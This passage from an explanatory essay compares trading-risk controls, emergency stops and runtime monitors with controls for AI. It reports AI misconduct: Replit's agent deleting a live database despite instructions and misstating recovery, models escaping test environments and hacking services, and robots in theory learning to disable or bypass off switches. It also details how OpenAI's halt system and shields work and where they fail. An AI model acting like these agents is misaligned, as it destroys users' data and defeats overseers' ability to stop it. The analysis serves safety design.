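When the market opened at 9:30 am, seven servers processed the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag switched on Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously because it had no working counter. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled but did not pass this on to the router.

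Technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Those servers still held Power Peg, so incoming orders switched it on there too.

By the time Knight stopped the orders, about 45 minutes after the market opened, it had turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades, involving 397 million shares in 154 stocks. It had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold short about $3.15 billion of shares, which it did not own and would have to buy back. Knight eventually lost more than $460 million. Other investors were also affected, as prices moved by more than 10% in 37 stocks while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume in each.

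The trades averaged only about 100 shares each, so a limit on the size of single orders would not have caught the problem. Knight limited the price of parent orders to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but this limit did not apply to orders for the opening auction that arrived before the opening, as these 212 had. Even if it had applied, it would not have stopped endless orders at normal prices, for which Knight needed a limit on the total.

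The unwanted shares went into an internal account at Knight, the 33 Account, which had a gross position limit of $2 million. "Gross" means that purchases and short sales add up instead of cancelling out. But Knight had not connected the limit to any software that could block orders. Senior staff saw the account growing on a monitoring screen that gave no automatic warnings, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

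A rough calculation gives an idea of what the missing connection cost. Forty-five minutes is 2,700 seconds, so if the positions grew steadily:

($3.5 billion + $3.15 billion) / 2,700 seconds ≈ $2.5 million per second

At that rate the account would have passed $2 million in about 0.8 seconds. The growth was probably slower at first, when only one server was faulty, but even at a tenth of the average rate the limit would have tripped in about eight seconds. Knight lost roughly 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, which on $2 million would be $140,000. The loss would have been somewhat higher because orders already on their way to the exchanges could still have gone through. A hard limit that low might have interrupted ordinary business on a busy day.

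Knight already had such a control in one of its trading groups, where software automatically shut down certain strategies when their losses reached a limit.

### Listing controls and looking for failures

Rule 15c3-5 had been in force for about a year when this happened, and Knight's staff had concluded that the company complied. In their assessment, they had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that these worked as intended. They had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned.

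The SEC objected to this method as well as to the missing limit. In the settlement announcement (SEC, 2013), Daniel Hawke, who led the agency's market abuse unit, said that brokers must examine every component and ask "what would happen if the component malfunctions" and what would limit the harm. Safety engineers do much the same in a hazard analysis, as with the rotating blade under its hinged cover. These questions are better at revealing a missing control than a list of existing ones. Knight's monitoring screen, for instance, belonged on its list because it displayed positions. Asking what would stop the router if it sent orders without end would have shown that Knight relied on someone happening to look at that screen and remembering the limit.

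Knight had also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used data from a weekend disaster test to quote prices on Monday morning and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but did not ask whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. In March 2012 the chief executive signed the annual certificate. Because of a drafting error that no one noticed, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls complied.

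Knight paid a $12 million penalty in the SEC's first case under the rule. The case is strong evidence that a firm needs a limit on its total exposure, but weaker evidence about how well such limits work, because the relevant limit was never switched on.

### When the limits were switched on

In several later cases, limits existed but were too loose. According to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016), Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions between late 2012 and mid-2014 because it had set its limits too high to have any effect. For one thinly traded stock, it allowed orders of up to 5 million shares.

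On 20 August 2013, a faulty software configuration led Goldman Sachs to send about 16,000 mispriced options orders in less than an hour (SEC, 2015). An employee on the team that monitored trading switched off the circuit breakers designed to block such orders. *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (The Star, 2015) reports that the employee believed he had the authority to do so, and that no one objected.

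The most detailed test took place in London on 2 May 2022, at Citigroup's main international broker. Its two regulators, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), each published an account titled *Final Notice* (2024). This time a person made the mistake, and the software did what its designers had specified for most of the morning.

A trader wanted to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the order form's field for units of a share index instead of the field for the basket's value, creating an order to sell 58 million units, worth $444 billion. The trader then looked at a field that normally displayed the basket's value. The price feed was down, so the software used a default price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked right.

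The software responded with 711 warnings in a single window, which had room for 18 lines. Of these, 65 came from hard limits and the rest from soft ones. One soft limit applied to the value of the whole basket and could have revealed the mistake, but without market data it produced only a message that the value could not be found. The trader did not scroll down, and overrode all the soft warnings with one click. The trader then clicked "OK" in another window that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times what the trader had intended.

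The hard limits were harder to get past. They capped each order in the basket at $2 billion and 200 million shares, and the trader could not override them. The FCA traced what happened to the basket:

| Stage | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket as the trader entered it | 349 | $444 billion |
| Blocked by hard limits at entry | 58 | $248 billion |
| Rejected because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7 billion |
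| Suspended by other automatic controls during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |

Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by the time the trader noticed and cancelled the rest, about 14 minutes after placing the order. Two monitoring teams had failed to raise the alarm. The sales coincided with a fall of just over 4% in a broad index of European shares, and Citigroup lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of about £62 million.

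Citigroup sold only about 0.3% of the mistaken basket, but this was still 24 times what the trader had meant to sell, so the automatic controls were at most a partial success. Luck and design both helped limit the sale. The trading algorithm was spreading the orders over the whole day, so most of the basket had not reached the market when the trader cancelled it.

Another hard limit, on the total value of a basket, would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, and by 2022 it was set at $4 billion. London had no such limit, so the software there checked each order separately, however large the total. The PRA also found that Citigroup had tested its systems one at a time but not how an order passed through all of them.

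Another control suspended trading in a stock after its price moved by a set percentage. Citigroup had raised the threshold from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when the pandemic made prices jump, and had never reviewed the change. It restored the 5% threshold four days after the incident. Within two weeks it had also added the $4 billion basket limit in London and cut the single-order limit from $2 billion to $250 million.

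Even the improved limits would miss some large mistakes. A limit has to be higher than the largest trade the firm might want to make, so a mistaken basket of $3 billion would still fall below the new cap, though it would be about 50 times too large. Limits of this kind can prevent ruinous losses, but the remaining mistakes can still be expensive. Catching those depends on soft warnings, which can achieve little when a trader can dismiss them with a single click, as happened here.

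Choosing and maintaining the limits is still a problem. In the 2026 findings of its *Market Access Rule*, FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, lists firms that set unreasonable thresholds, firms that cannot justify the ones they chose, and firms without procedures to ensure that temporary changes expire. Such cases probably make limits look less effective than they are, because regulators investigate the orders that get through, while blocked orders usually leave no public trace.

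### From orders to AI agents

The first assumption of the tool-reliability framing was that a number fixed in advance can cap the harm. Trading largely supports this assumption, but it is an unusually favourable case because money has a unit, positions add up to a meaningful total, and every order must pass through a point where software can check it before it takes effect.

Much of what AI agents do has these properties too. If a company gives a purchasing agent a payment card with a $500 limit, the bank will decline a $600 purchase whether the agent has misread its instructions, made something up or fallen for a fraud. The company doesn't need to understand the model to know the most it can lose on the card.

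Such a cap protects only its owner, as in the flash crash. Peter Atanasoff, a former finance consultant, gave IT Brew the example of a retailer whose agent orders a year's stock from China and searches a marketplace for the best price. A spending cap would limit that retailer's losses but would not stop prices from jumping if many retailers' agents placed similar orders on the same day. Atanasoff pointed out that these marketplaces have no circuit breakers.

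Access permissions are the simplest kind of limit, because they either allow an action or block it. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. Lemkin reported that the agent had deleted his live database, with records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although he had told it to make no changes without permission. The agent also incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones.

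Lemkin's instruction was in the agent's text input, but it worked like a soft limit because the agent could still run the command. Separating the databases creates a hard limit, because an agent with access only to the development database cannot delete the live one, whatever it has misunderstood. Separation does not help when the agent's job is to work on live data. In that case, a single command can do all the damage, so capping the number of commands would be useless, and the operator has to block particular kinds of command, such as deletion.

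A hard limit also has to be beyond the agent's control. Rule 15c3-5 prevents customers from controlling a broker's financial limits, and Goldman Sachs's circuit breakers stopped working once an employee lifted them. If an agent can change its own permissions or persuade an employee to change them, the limit is only as reliable as the agent's or the employee's judgement.

Harmful text has no unit that software can add up, as a broker's software adds up what the firm has bought and sold. A developer can limit how many messages a user sends or how long the answers are, which controls costs and slows down spam. But these limits don't measure harm, because a single wrong sentence about a drug dose can kill someone, while a very long answer can be harmless. Developers can also have a second model score how dangerous an answer looks and block it above some threshold, but the score is an estimate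 and may be wrong.

Limits on totals are also hard to apply to chatbots. Knight's router built up billions of dollars in trades of about 100 shares each, and a limit on the total would have caught it. Someone can likewise split a dangerous project into many harmless-looking questions and put them to several chatbots, but no single account tracks the combined answers. Text is also difficult to take back. After the flash crash, the exchanges cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices. A developer can correct a chatbot's model after it gives bad medical advice, but a patient may already have followed that advice.

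## Emergency stops and kill switches

A pre-set limit blocks a single action and leaves the rest of the system running. When the system itself has gone wrong, operators need a way to halt all of it. Machines have emergency stops for this, and software has kill switches, which are manual or automatic mechanisms that immediately halt a system or cancel its pending actions. Both depend on the second assumption of the tool-reliability framing, that stopping the system is safe and nothing opposes the stop.

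### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, sorts stops into three categories by what happens to the power. The first three columns below follow the sensor maker wenglor's page *Stop Category* and a summary by Schneider Electric. The last column adds what must be true for the stop to be safe.

| Category | What happens | Allowed in an emergency? | What has to be true |
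|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The power to the motors goes off immediately | Yes | The machine is harmless without power |
| 1 | The motors bring the machine to a halt, then the power goes off | Yes | The controls work for a moment longer, and the machine is harmless without power |
| 2 | The motors bring the machine to a halt, and the power stays on | No | The controls keep working for as long as anyone is nearby |

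A category 0 stop suits the robot arm in the car factory, because its brakes close when the current stops. A heavy grinding wheel can keep spinning for minutes without power, so a category 1 stop, which uses the motor to slow the wheel before cutting the power, is safer. Some equipment is dangerous without power. An electromagnet holding a steel plate above a factory floor drops the plate when the current stops, so the designer has to leave the magnet out of the emergency stop.

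ISO 13850, the standard for emergency stops, allows only stop categories 0 and 1, and wenglor limits category 2 to changes of operating mode. The likely reason is that people often press an emergency stop because they no longer trust the controls, and a category 2 stop relies on those controls to keep a powered motor still. A category 1 stop also relies on them, but only until the power goes off.

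An emergency stop also needs somebody to press it. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops* explains that a single human action must trigger it, and that the standards class it as a "complementary protective measure" because it does not keep people away from the danger. A factory that has an emergency stop still needs the fence around a robot arm.

### A kill switch for the stock market

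On 28 September 2012, eight weeks after Knight Capital's faulty router ran for 45 minutes, the main US stock exchanges sent the SEC a plan for a kill switch. They had drafted it with brokers, investment firms and clearing organisations as the Industry Working Group (2012). The group explained that Knight's orders had not moved prices far enough for the existing circuit breakers to halt trading, or for the exchanges to cancel the trades afterwards. It therefore wanted the switch to trigger based on how much a single firm had bought and sold.

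The group called its measure "peak net notional exposure". For each stock *i*, the exchange takes the number of shares the firm has bought since the opening, *bᵢ*, subtracts the number it has sold, *sᵢ*, ignores the sign and multiplies by the price, *pᵢ*. It then adds up the results:

exposure = Σ |bᵢ − sᵢ| × pᵢ

In the group's example, a firm buys 100 shares of XYZ at $10 and sells 40, leaving it $600 long. It also shorts 100 shares of ABC at $5 and buys back 20, leaving it $400 short. Its exposure is the sum of the two, $1,000. If long and short positions cancelled out, the exposure would be only $200, and Knight's $3.5 billion of unwanted purchases and $3.15 billion of short sales would have counted as $350 million.

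Purchases and sales of the same stock do cancel out, however. A faulty program could repeatedly buy a million shares at $10.05 and sell them at $10.00, losing $50,000 each time while its exposure kept returning to zero. The group was still examining other ideas, including triggers based on trading volume.

The proposed sequence had four steps:

1. The exchange sends an automatic alert when a firm's exposure reaches a set percentage of its limit.
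2. The firm finds out why, and raises the limit if that is appropriate.
3. If the exposure passes the limit, the exchange shuts down the firm's trading session.
4. Trading restarts only after an authorised person at the firm has confirmed by voice that it should, and the exchange has accepted this.

The design's main strength is that the switch sits outside the firm, so it still works when the firm's software fails. The second step weakens this protection, because a firm that has misunderstood its own problem can raise the limit and keep trading. Each exchange would also see only the trades on its own market, so a firm with a $100 million limit at each of ten exchanges could build up $1 billion of exposure before the last of them shut it out. The group suggested studying a central control at the company that clears US share trades, but only as a longer-term project. It wrote that preliminary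 data showed the plan would have helped in recent events, but gave no figures.

Four days later the SEC held a public roundtable on market technology. Almost everyone supported kill switches in principle, but many worried that they would be triggered at the wrong moment. Anna Ewing, Nasdaq's chief information officer, warned against treating a kill switch as "the big red easy button", according to BusinessTech's *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012). Lou Steinberg, chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, feared that an exchange might automatically cut off a firm that was helping to steady the market. The flash crash of 2010 supports this concern, because prices fell faster as firms withdrew. According to The Regulatory Review's *Discussion of Securities Market "Kill Switch" Dominates SEC Roundtable*, Steinberg also argued that automatic switches could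 do more harm than manual ones because they are as likely to malfunction as any other software.

Mary Schapiro, then chair of the SEC, asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better. *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry's trade association, SIFMA, reports that the panellists agreed simplicity was important but still wanted several thresholds, and time to explain themselves before a switch was triggered. Extra thresholds reduce the number of false alarms, but a firm can lose a great deal while it explains itself, and Knight's staff had gone most of an hour without finding the cause of their problem. Schapiro also rejected the idea that stopping was purely a commercial decision for each firm, because a firm that keeps trading can harm other investors.

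The discussion led to a request a year later. A technical failure stopped trading on Nasdaq for three hours in August 2013, and the following month SEC officials asked the stock and options exchanges to create kill switches, according to NICE Actimize's *Kill switches* (2013). The exchanges were responding to accidents in ordinary trading software, not to the debate about AI.

### The stop button in European law

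The European Union put the duty on the trading firms themselves. *Article 12 Kill functionality*, part of Regulation 2017/589, requires a firm that trades by algorithm to be able to cancel immediately any or all of its unexecuted orders, including those from clients, on any or all of the markets it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Without that information, it could not cancel only a faulty algorithm's orders.

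In *Kill functionality* (2017), ESMA, the EU's financial markets regulator, told firms that they did not have to connect all their systems to one button. A firm can combine switches with written procedures, as long as a single decision leads to the immediate withdrawal of all its orders or any subset of them. Where a firm has a single button, ESMA recommended gradual procedures to limit the risk of disorder in the market.

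Cancelling orders does not undo completed trades, and it achieves little if a faulty program immediately sends new orders. To stop a router like Knight's, a firm also has to block new orders, a step that Article 12 itself does not mention.

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, applies a similar idea to many more industries. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, a legal category that includes software for recruitment and border control. The person overseeing such a system must be able to "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" that stops it in a safe state (European Commission, *Article 14*). This duty was due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026. That summer, the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have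 their own EU safety rules. The EU amended the law partly because the technical standards explaining how to comply were late, according to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

Those standards have a lot to settle, because "safe state" is a term from machine safety and many high-risk systems are not machines. Suppose an employer stops a program that ranks job applicants. The people it has wrongly rejected stay rejected, and there may be nobody to read the remaining applications. Article 14 deals with the first problem separately, by requiring that the overseer can override or reverse the system's output. The article sets no time limit for the halt. In IEC's example, a rotating blade had one second to stop, which the engineer could derive from how fast somebody might reach under the cover. It is hard to see how anyone would derive such a figure for recruitment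 software.

### Robots that learn from being stopped

Rotating blades and trading programs do nothing to keep themselves running, but AI researchers had long suspected that a more capable machine might. In a 1951 radio talk, Alan Turing mentioned "turning off the power at strategic moments" as a way to keep thinking machines subservient. In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that self-preservation is a useful subgoal for almost any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell put it more simply: you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. The older engineering had no real counterpart to this concern.

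In 2016 two groups of researchers tried to design the problem away. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, studied reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as it can. Their example is a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. Carrying boxes in is the more important job. But it rains half the time, and then a person has to shut the robot down and bring it inside, so that it earns nothing. If we ignore the time spent on the way, a trip outside is now worth

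½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5

on average. This is less than 0.6, so the robot learns to stay indoors, although nobody wanted to teach it that. In the same way, a robot that loses reward whenever someone presses its stop button might learn to disable the button.

Orseau and Armstrong wanted the robot to learn as if nobody would ever interrupt it again. They treat an interruption as a temporary change to the robot's behaviour rather than as part of its surroundings. In a situation *s*, the robot chooses an action *a* with probability

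θ·I(s)·π_stop(a|s) + (1 − θ·I(s))·π(a|s)

Here π is the behaviour the robot has learned and π_stop is the behaviour the operator imposes, such as standing still. I(s) indicates whether the situation calls for an interruption, and θ is the probability that the interruption then takes effect. The robot is safely interruptible if the influence of interruptions on what it learns fades over time.

Whether this happens depends on the learning method. Two standard methods, Q-learning and Sarsa, both estimate the value Q of each action from the reward *r* it brings plus the value of what comes next, which they discount by a factor γ:

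- Q-learning: r + γ · (value of the *best* action in the next situation)
- Sarsa: r + γ · (value of the action the robot *actually takes* next)

Suppose an operator freezes the robot as it leaves the warehouse. Sarsa records that leaving leads to standing still, and lowers the value it assigns to leaving. Q-learning uses the value of the best action the robot could have taken outside, so the freeze doesn't affect its estimate. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, and that a simple change makes Sarsa safely interruptible too.

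The proof concerns what the robot learns and does not guarantee that the robot stops. It requires the robot to try every action in every situation again and again, which an interruption that always worked could prevent. So θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. One of Orseau and Armstrong's schedules is θ = 1 − c/log *t* at step *t*, where *c* is at most 1. If *c* is 1, about one interruption in 14 would still have no effect at the millionth step. A designer can choose a smaller *c*, and the operator can press again a moment later, but no factory would accept an emergency stop that was designed to fail some of the time.

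Orseau and Armstrong also assumed that the designer had given the robot the right rewards, an assumption that *Concrete Problems* questioned the same year.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from the opposite assumption, that people cannot write down exactly what they want. It calls the ability to turn a system off "one of the primary tools" against a misbehaving AI, which is a much bigger role than machine engineers give an emergency stop.

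The game has two players, a human and a robot that wants to do what is best for the human. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U. The human knows whether U is positive or negative, but the robot knows only the probabilities. The robot can act at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative.

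Suppose U is +10 or −20 at even odds:

| The robot's choice | If U = +10 | If U = −20 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −5 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for the human | +10 | 0 | +5 |

Waiting is best because the human removes the bad outcome and keeps the good one. This holds for any probabilities. A robot that waits receives max(U, 0), the larger of U and zero. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as zero, so its average is at least as large as the average of either:

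E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The right-hand side is the best the robot can do without the human. The two sides are equal only if the robot is sure that U is not negative, or sure that it is not positive. Otherwise, the robot gains by waiting, even when it expects the action to be good. If U is +20 or −10 at even odds, acting at once is worth 5 on average, and waiting is worth 10.

The gain comes entirely from the human's knowledge of U. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) makes this explicit by drawing U at random at the start and showing it only to the human. If lightning switched the robot off half the time, regardless of U, waiting would be worth −2.5 in the first example, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

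People can misjudge when to stop a machine. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear and the toddler has no idea when stopping is sensible, so giving the toddler an off switch would be irresponsible. In their model, the human allows an action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to the human and β is how error-prone the human is. When β is close to zero, the human is almost always right. As β grows, the choice approaches a coin toss. Mistakes are most common when little is at stake.

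A simpler version shows how much confidence matters. Let the human make the wrong choice with probability *e*, and let the robot be 99% sure that U is +10, with a 1% chance that it is −20:

- Acting at once is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7.
- Waiting is worth 9.9 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × *e* = 9.9 − 10.1*e*.

Waiting is better only if *e* is below about 2%, so this robot has a reason to bypass the switch if the human misjudges one request in 20. A completely certain robot gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect human, and any mistake that blocks a good action makes waiting worse. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) confirms for several models of an imperfect human that the robot leaves its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, though uncertainty may not be enough.

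This is a serious limitation because a robot that keeps learning what people want will usually become more certain of it, and so lose its incentive to defer to them. Little is lost if it has learned correctly, but people most need an off switch when a machine is confident and wrong.

The two proposals also differ on what a robot should learn from an interruption. Orseau and Armstrong's robot should learn nothing, while Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot should treat the interruption as evidence that its action was bad. A designer has to decide whether the person pressing the button is correcting the robot or stopping it for another reason, such as to carry it in from the rain.

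Neither result transfers directly to large language models. Developers often train these models with methods that, like Sarsa, learn from the model's own actions, and the models contain no explicit U to be uncertain about. Some models have also acted against shutdown in tests. An operator therefore cannot assume that a model won't resist being stopped, and is better off with a stop that works whatever the model does.

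### OpenAI's pauses and its halt system

In July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes two pauses that followed. OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in any research job that could execute code or use tools with internet access. Later, it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it strengthened the test environments and extended its monitoring. When it announced this second pause on 18 August, its largest planned training run was still on hold, but smaller ones continued.

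Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic, a rival developer, argued that its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require such a pause. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* reported that by late September Anthropic had admitted that its agents had also escaped from a test environment and hacked three organisations, which weakens that argument.

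The second OpenAI pause followed a failed stop. On 20 September a research model that was supposed to be offline found a gap in the network filter and used it to consult an outside chatbot about a research question. According to TechSpot, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, but the automatic shutdown failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. There is no report that the model interfered with the shutdown. This looks like an ordinary failure of a safety function, the kind engineers test for in factories.

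OpenAI paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. It decided to start a new training run rather than resume training the model involved. On 23 October it announced that it had resumed frontier training, now without internet access, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

In November, OpenAI's *Control Room* presented a central halt system for the company's research computers. The system stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署"Control Room"控制系统* (2026), explains the steps. The monitoring system sends Control Room the identifier of the job to be halted. A model needs computing time for everything it writes, and the next time the job requests some, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission. If Control Room has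 marked the job as terminated, the software denies the request. The delay of up to 35 seconds occurs because the software briefly stores recent permissions instead of checking each time. OpenAI is working to remove this delay.

If Control Room breaks down, or somebody disables or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until Control Room is working again. This is fail-safe design, like the brakes on the robot arm. A model that attacked Control Room would therefore stop itself, along with every other job that depends on it. An outage is expensive for OpenAI but puts nobody in danger.

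The 35 seconds start only once a person or a system has decided to stop the job. In September, about 18 minutes passed before a person acknowledged the alert. A working halt system would have saved the two and a half hours that followed, but not those 18 minutes. Under the rules OpenAI announced in August, staff also have up to 30 minutes to establish that a top-priority alert is false before they are expected to pause the activity. Even 35 seconds can be slow for some tasks. At its average rate, Knight Capital would have built up about $86 million of unwanted positions in that time.

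Refusing computing time resembles a category 0 stop, since it cuts the model off whatever it is doing. This may not leave an agent's work in a safe state. If an agent is moving a customer database and has deleted the old copy but not finished writing the new one, an immediate halt leaves no complete copy. The equivalent of a category 1 stop would let the agent finish or undo the step first, but this means trusting the agent a little longer, just after somebody has decided to stop it. A program the agent has already started on another computer may also keep running, because it no longer needs the model.

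Research jobs avoid most of these difficulties. Halting a training run loses time and money, but no customer depends on the run, so it is about as favourable a case for a kill switch as there is in AI. Control Room covers research. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI says it has other means of taking down its public models, where a withdrawal also affects users.

People also resist stopping when it is expensive, even in research. OpenAI wrote in August that its new security standards had meant "great cost and delays to frontier research", and a company competing with others has a reason to stop late and restart early. Trading firms had the same incentive in 2012, so the exchanges wanted the power to shut them out and to approve the restart.

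OpenAI has no outside body in that position, but in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, it proposed that developers, including itself, should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It said it was still working towards full safety cases.

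## Monitors and fallback controllers

A kill switch works only if someone decides to use it, and some machines, such as aircraft in flight, are not safe when their controls stop. Engineers deal with both problems by adding a runtime monitor, like the one Dietterich and Horvitz recommended for AI, and a fallback controller, which takes over when the monitor rejects the main controller's proposed action.

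The design lets engineers use a component they cannot verify, such as a neural network or a human pilot. It works only if a simple check can detect danger, which is the third assumption of the tool-reliability framing.

### Sha's Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha set out the idea in his 2001 article "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". It came from industrial control, the subject of an earlier paper by Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (1995). Crenshaw (2008), a doctoral student of Sha's, describes the resulting Simplex architecture as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

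Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the principle with a sorting example. A programmer has a slow sorting program that they have proved correct and a fast one that they cannot verify. The computer tries the fast one first. A small verified program lets it rearrange the list but not add, delete or change any items, then checks the order in one pass. If the order is wrong or the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The final list is therefore correct even if the fast program fails.

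A sorted list is easy to check, but often nobody can tell whether a steering command is the correct one. Sha therefore has the monitor check something easier, whether the simple controller could still keep the machine safe after the command. If it could, the monitor allows the complex controller's command without confirming that it is correct.

This requires distinguishing admissible states from recoverable ones. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as admissible if it breaks no safety rule, and recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the machine safe from then on. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), a tutorial by Hobbs, Mote and colleagues from the US Air Force's research laboratory, gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour. The car's state is admissible because it has not hit anything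 yet, but it is not recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time.

The architecture repeats four steps many times a second:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor predicts the state the machine would be in at the next check.
3. If that state is recoverable, the monitor passes the command on.
4. If it is not, the fallback controller takes over.

For example, a warehouse cart might be heading for a wall at 4 metres per second, with brakes that slow it by 2 m/s every second. At speed *v* it needs *v*²/(2 × 2) metres to stop. The monitor checks ten times a second, and the cart is now 4.5 metres from the wall.

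| Proposed command | Speed after 0.1 s | Distance left | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the speed | 4.0 m/s | 4.10 m | 4.00 m | The monitor accepts |
| Accelerate at 2 m/s² | 4.2 m/s | 4.09 m | 4.41 m | The monitor rejects, and the cart brakes |

The cart starts in a recoverable state, meaning that braking can stop it before the wall. The monitor accepts only commands that lead to another recoverable state, so braking still works whenever it rejects one. The cart therefore never hits the wall, even if the complex controller issues commands at random. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can also replace the complex controller without repeating the proof.

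The designer must also decide when to hand control back. If the monitor returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the machine may switch rapidly between the two controllers and wear out its motors. A "latched" design keeps the fallback in control until a separate condition is met, such as an operator's approval.

Sha writes that engineers still have to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, that the simple one runs on time, and that it works despite all the faults they have planned for. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) shows that the second condition can easily fail, because an operating system crash can stop both the monitor and the fallback. One remedy is to put both on a separate chip, as in *S3A* (2012). That paper also lists pacemakers and avionics among the uses of Simplex.

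Sha's main real-world example is the Boeing 777. Its normal flight-control software was new and complex, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747, which had been in service for more than 25 years. The aircraft was supposed to stay within the conditions in which the older laws could keep it stable, so that pilots got the benefits of the new software without depending on it.

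### Drones and learning systems

The standards body ASTM International turned this design into a standard for unmanned aircraft, F3269, first published in 2017. The standard allows several fallbacks side by side, such as one that avoids the ground, one that avoids other aircraft and one that keeps the drone out of forbidden airspace. These can conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe a system that handles the most urgent danger first, as a pilot would, and may therefore enter forbidden airspace to avoid a hill. A single program that handles all the dangers together can find a better maneuver, but costs far more to develop.

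A classic Simplex system needs a verified fallback, which is a problem if the best available fallback is also a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a system that checks the fallback's plans instead of verifying the fallback itself. At each step, the fallback proposes a complete route to safety. If the route passes the check, the system stores it and lets the main controller act. If a later route fails, the system follows the last one that passed. In simulations, this prevented collisions between F-16s flown by neural networks that occasionally issued unsafe commands.

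Reinforcement learning adds another difficulty, because the system may try something disastrous while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues put a monitor called a shield between the learner and its surroundings, both during training and afterwards. In their example, the learner opens and closes the inlet valve of a 100-litre hot-water tank and tries to save energy. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second when the valve is open and out at up to 1 litre per second. The valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry.

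A computer derives the shield from these rules and a rough model of the tank. It treats the problem as a game in which the tank always does the worst thing the model allows, and finds the states from which the learner can still win. The shield then forbids any action that leaves those states:

- Above 93 litres, it does not let the learner open the valve. Three seconds at 2 litres per second add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 could fill the tank to 100.
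- When the level gets too low, it opens the valve until there are 4 litres in the tank. A closed valve has to stay closed for three seconds, in which the tank can lose 3 litres.

The learner decides everything in between. This solves the problem that Amodei and colleagues called safe exploration, as long as somebody can write down the rules and model the surroundings. If the inlet could deliver 3 litres per second, more than the model allows, opening it at 93 litres could add 9 litres and flood the room. The proof does not rule this out, because it counts any behaviour that the model excludes as a win for the shield.

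The learner may also come to depend on the shield. When the shield replaces a dangerous action with a safe one, the designer can give the learner the reward for the safe one. Nothing then trains the learner to avoid the dangerous action, so it may keep choosing it. Punishing the learner for the attempt helps but doesn't guarantee that it will stop, so Alshiekh and colleagues keep the shield on after training with either reward scheme.

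### A safe following distance

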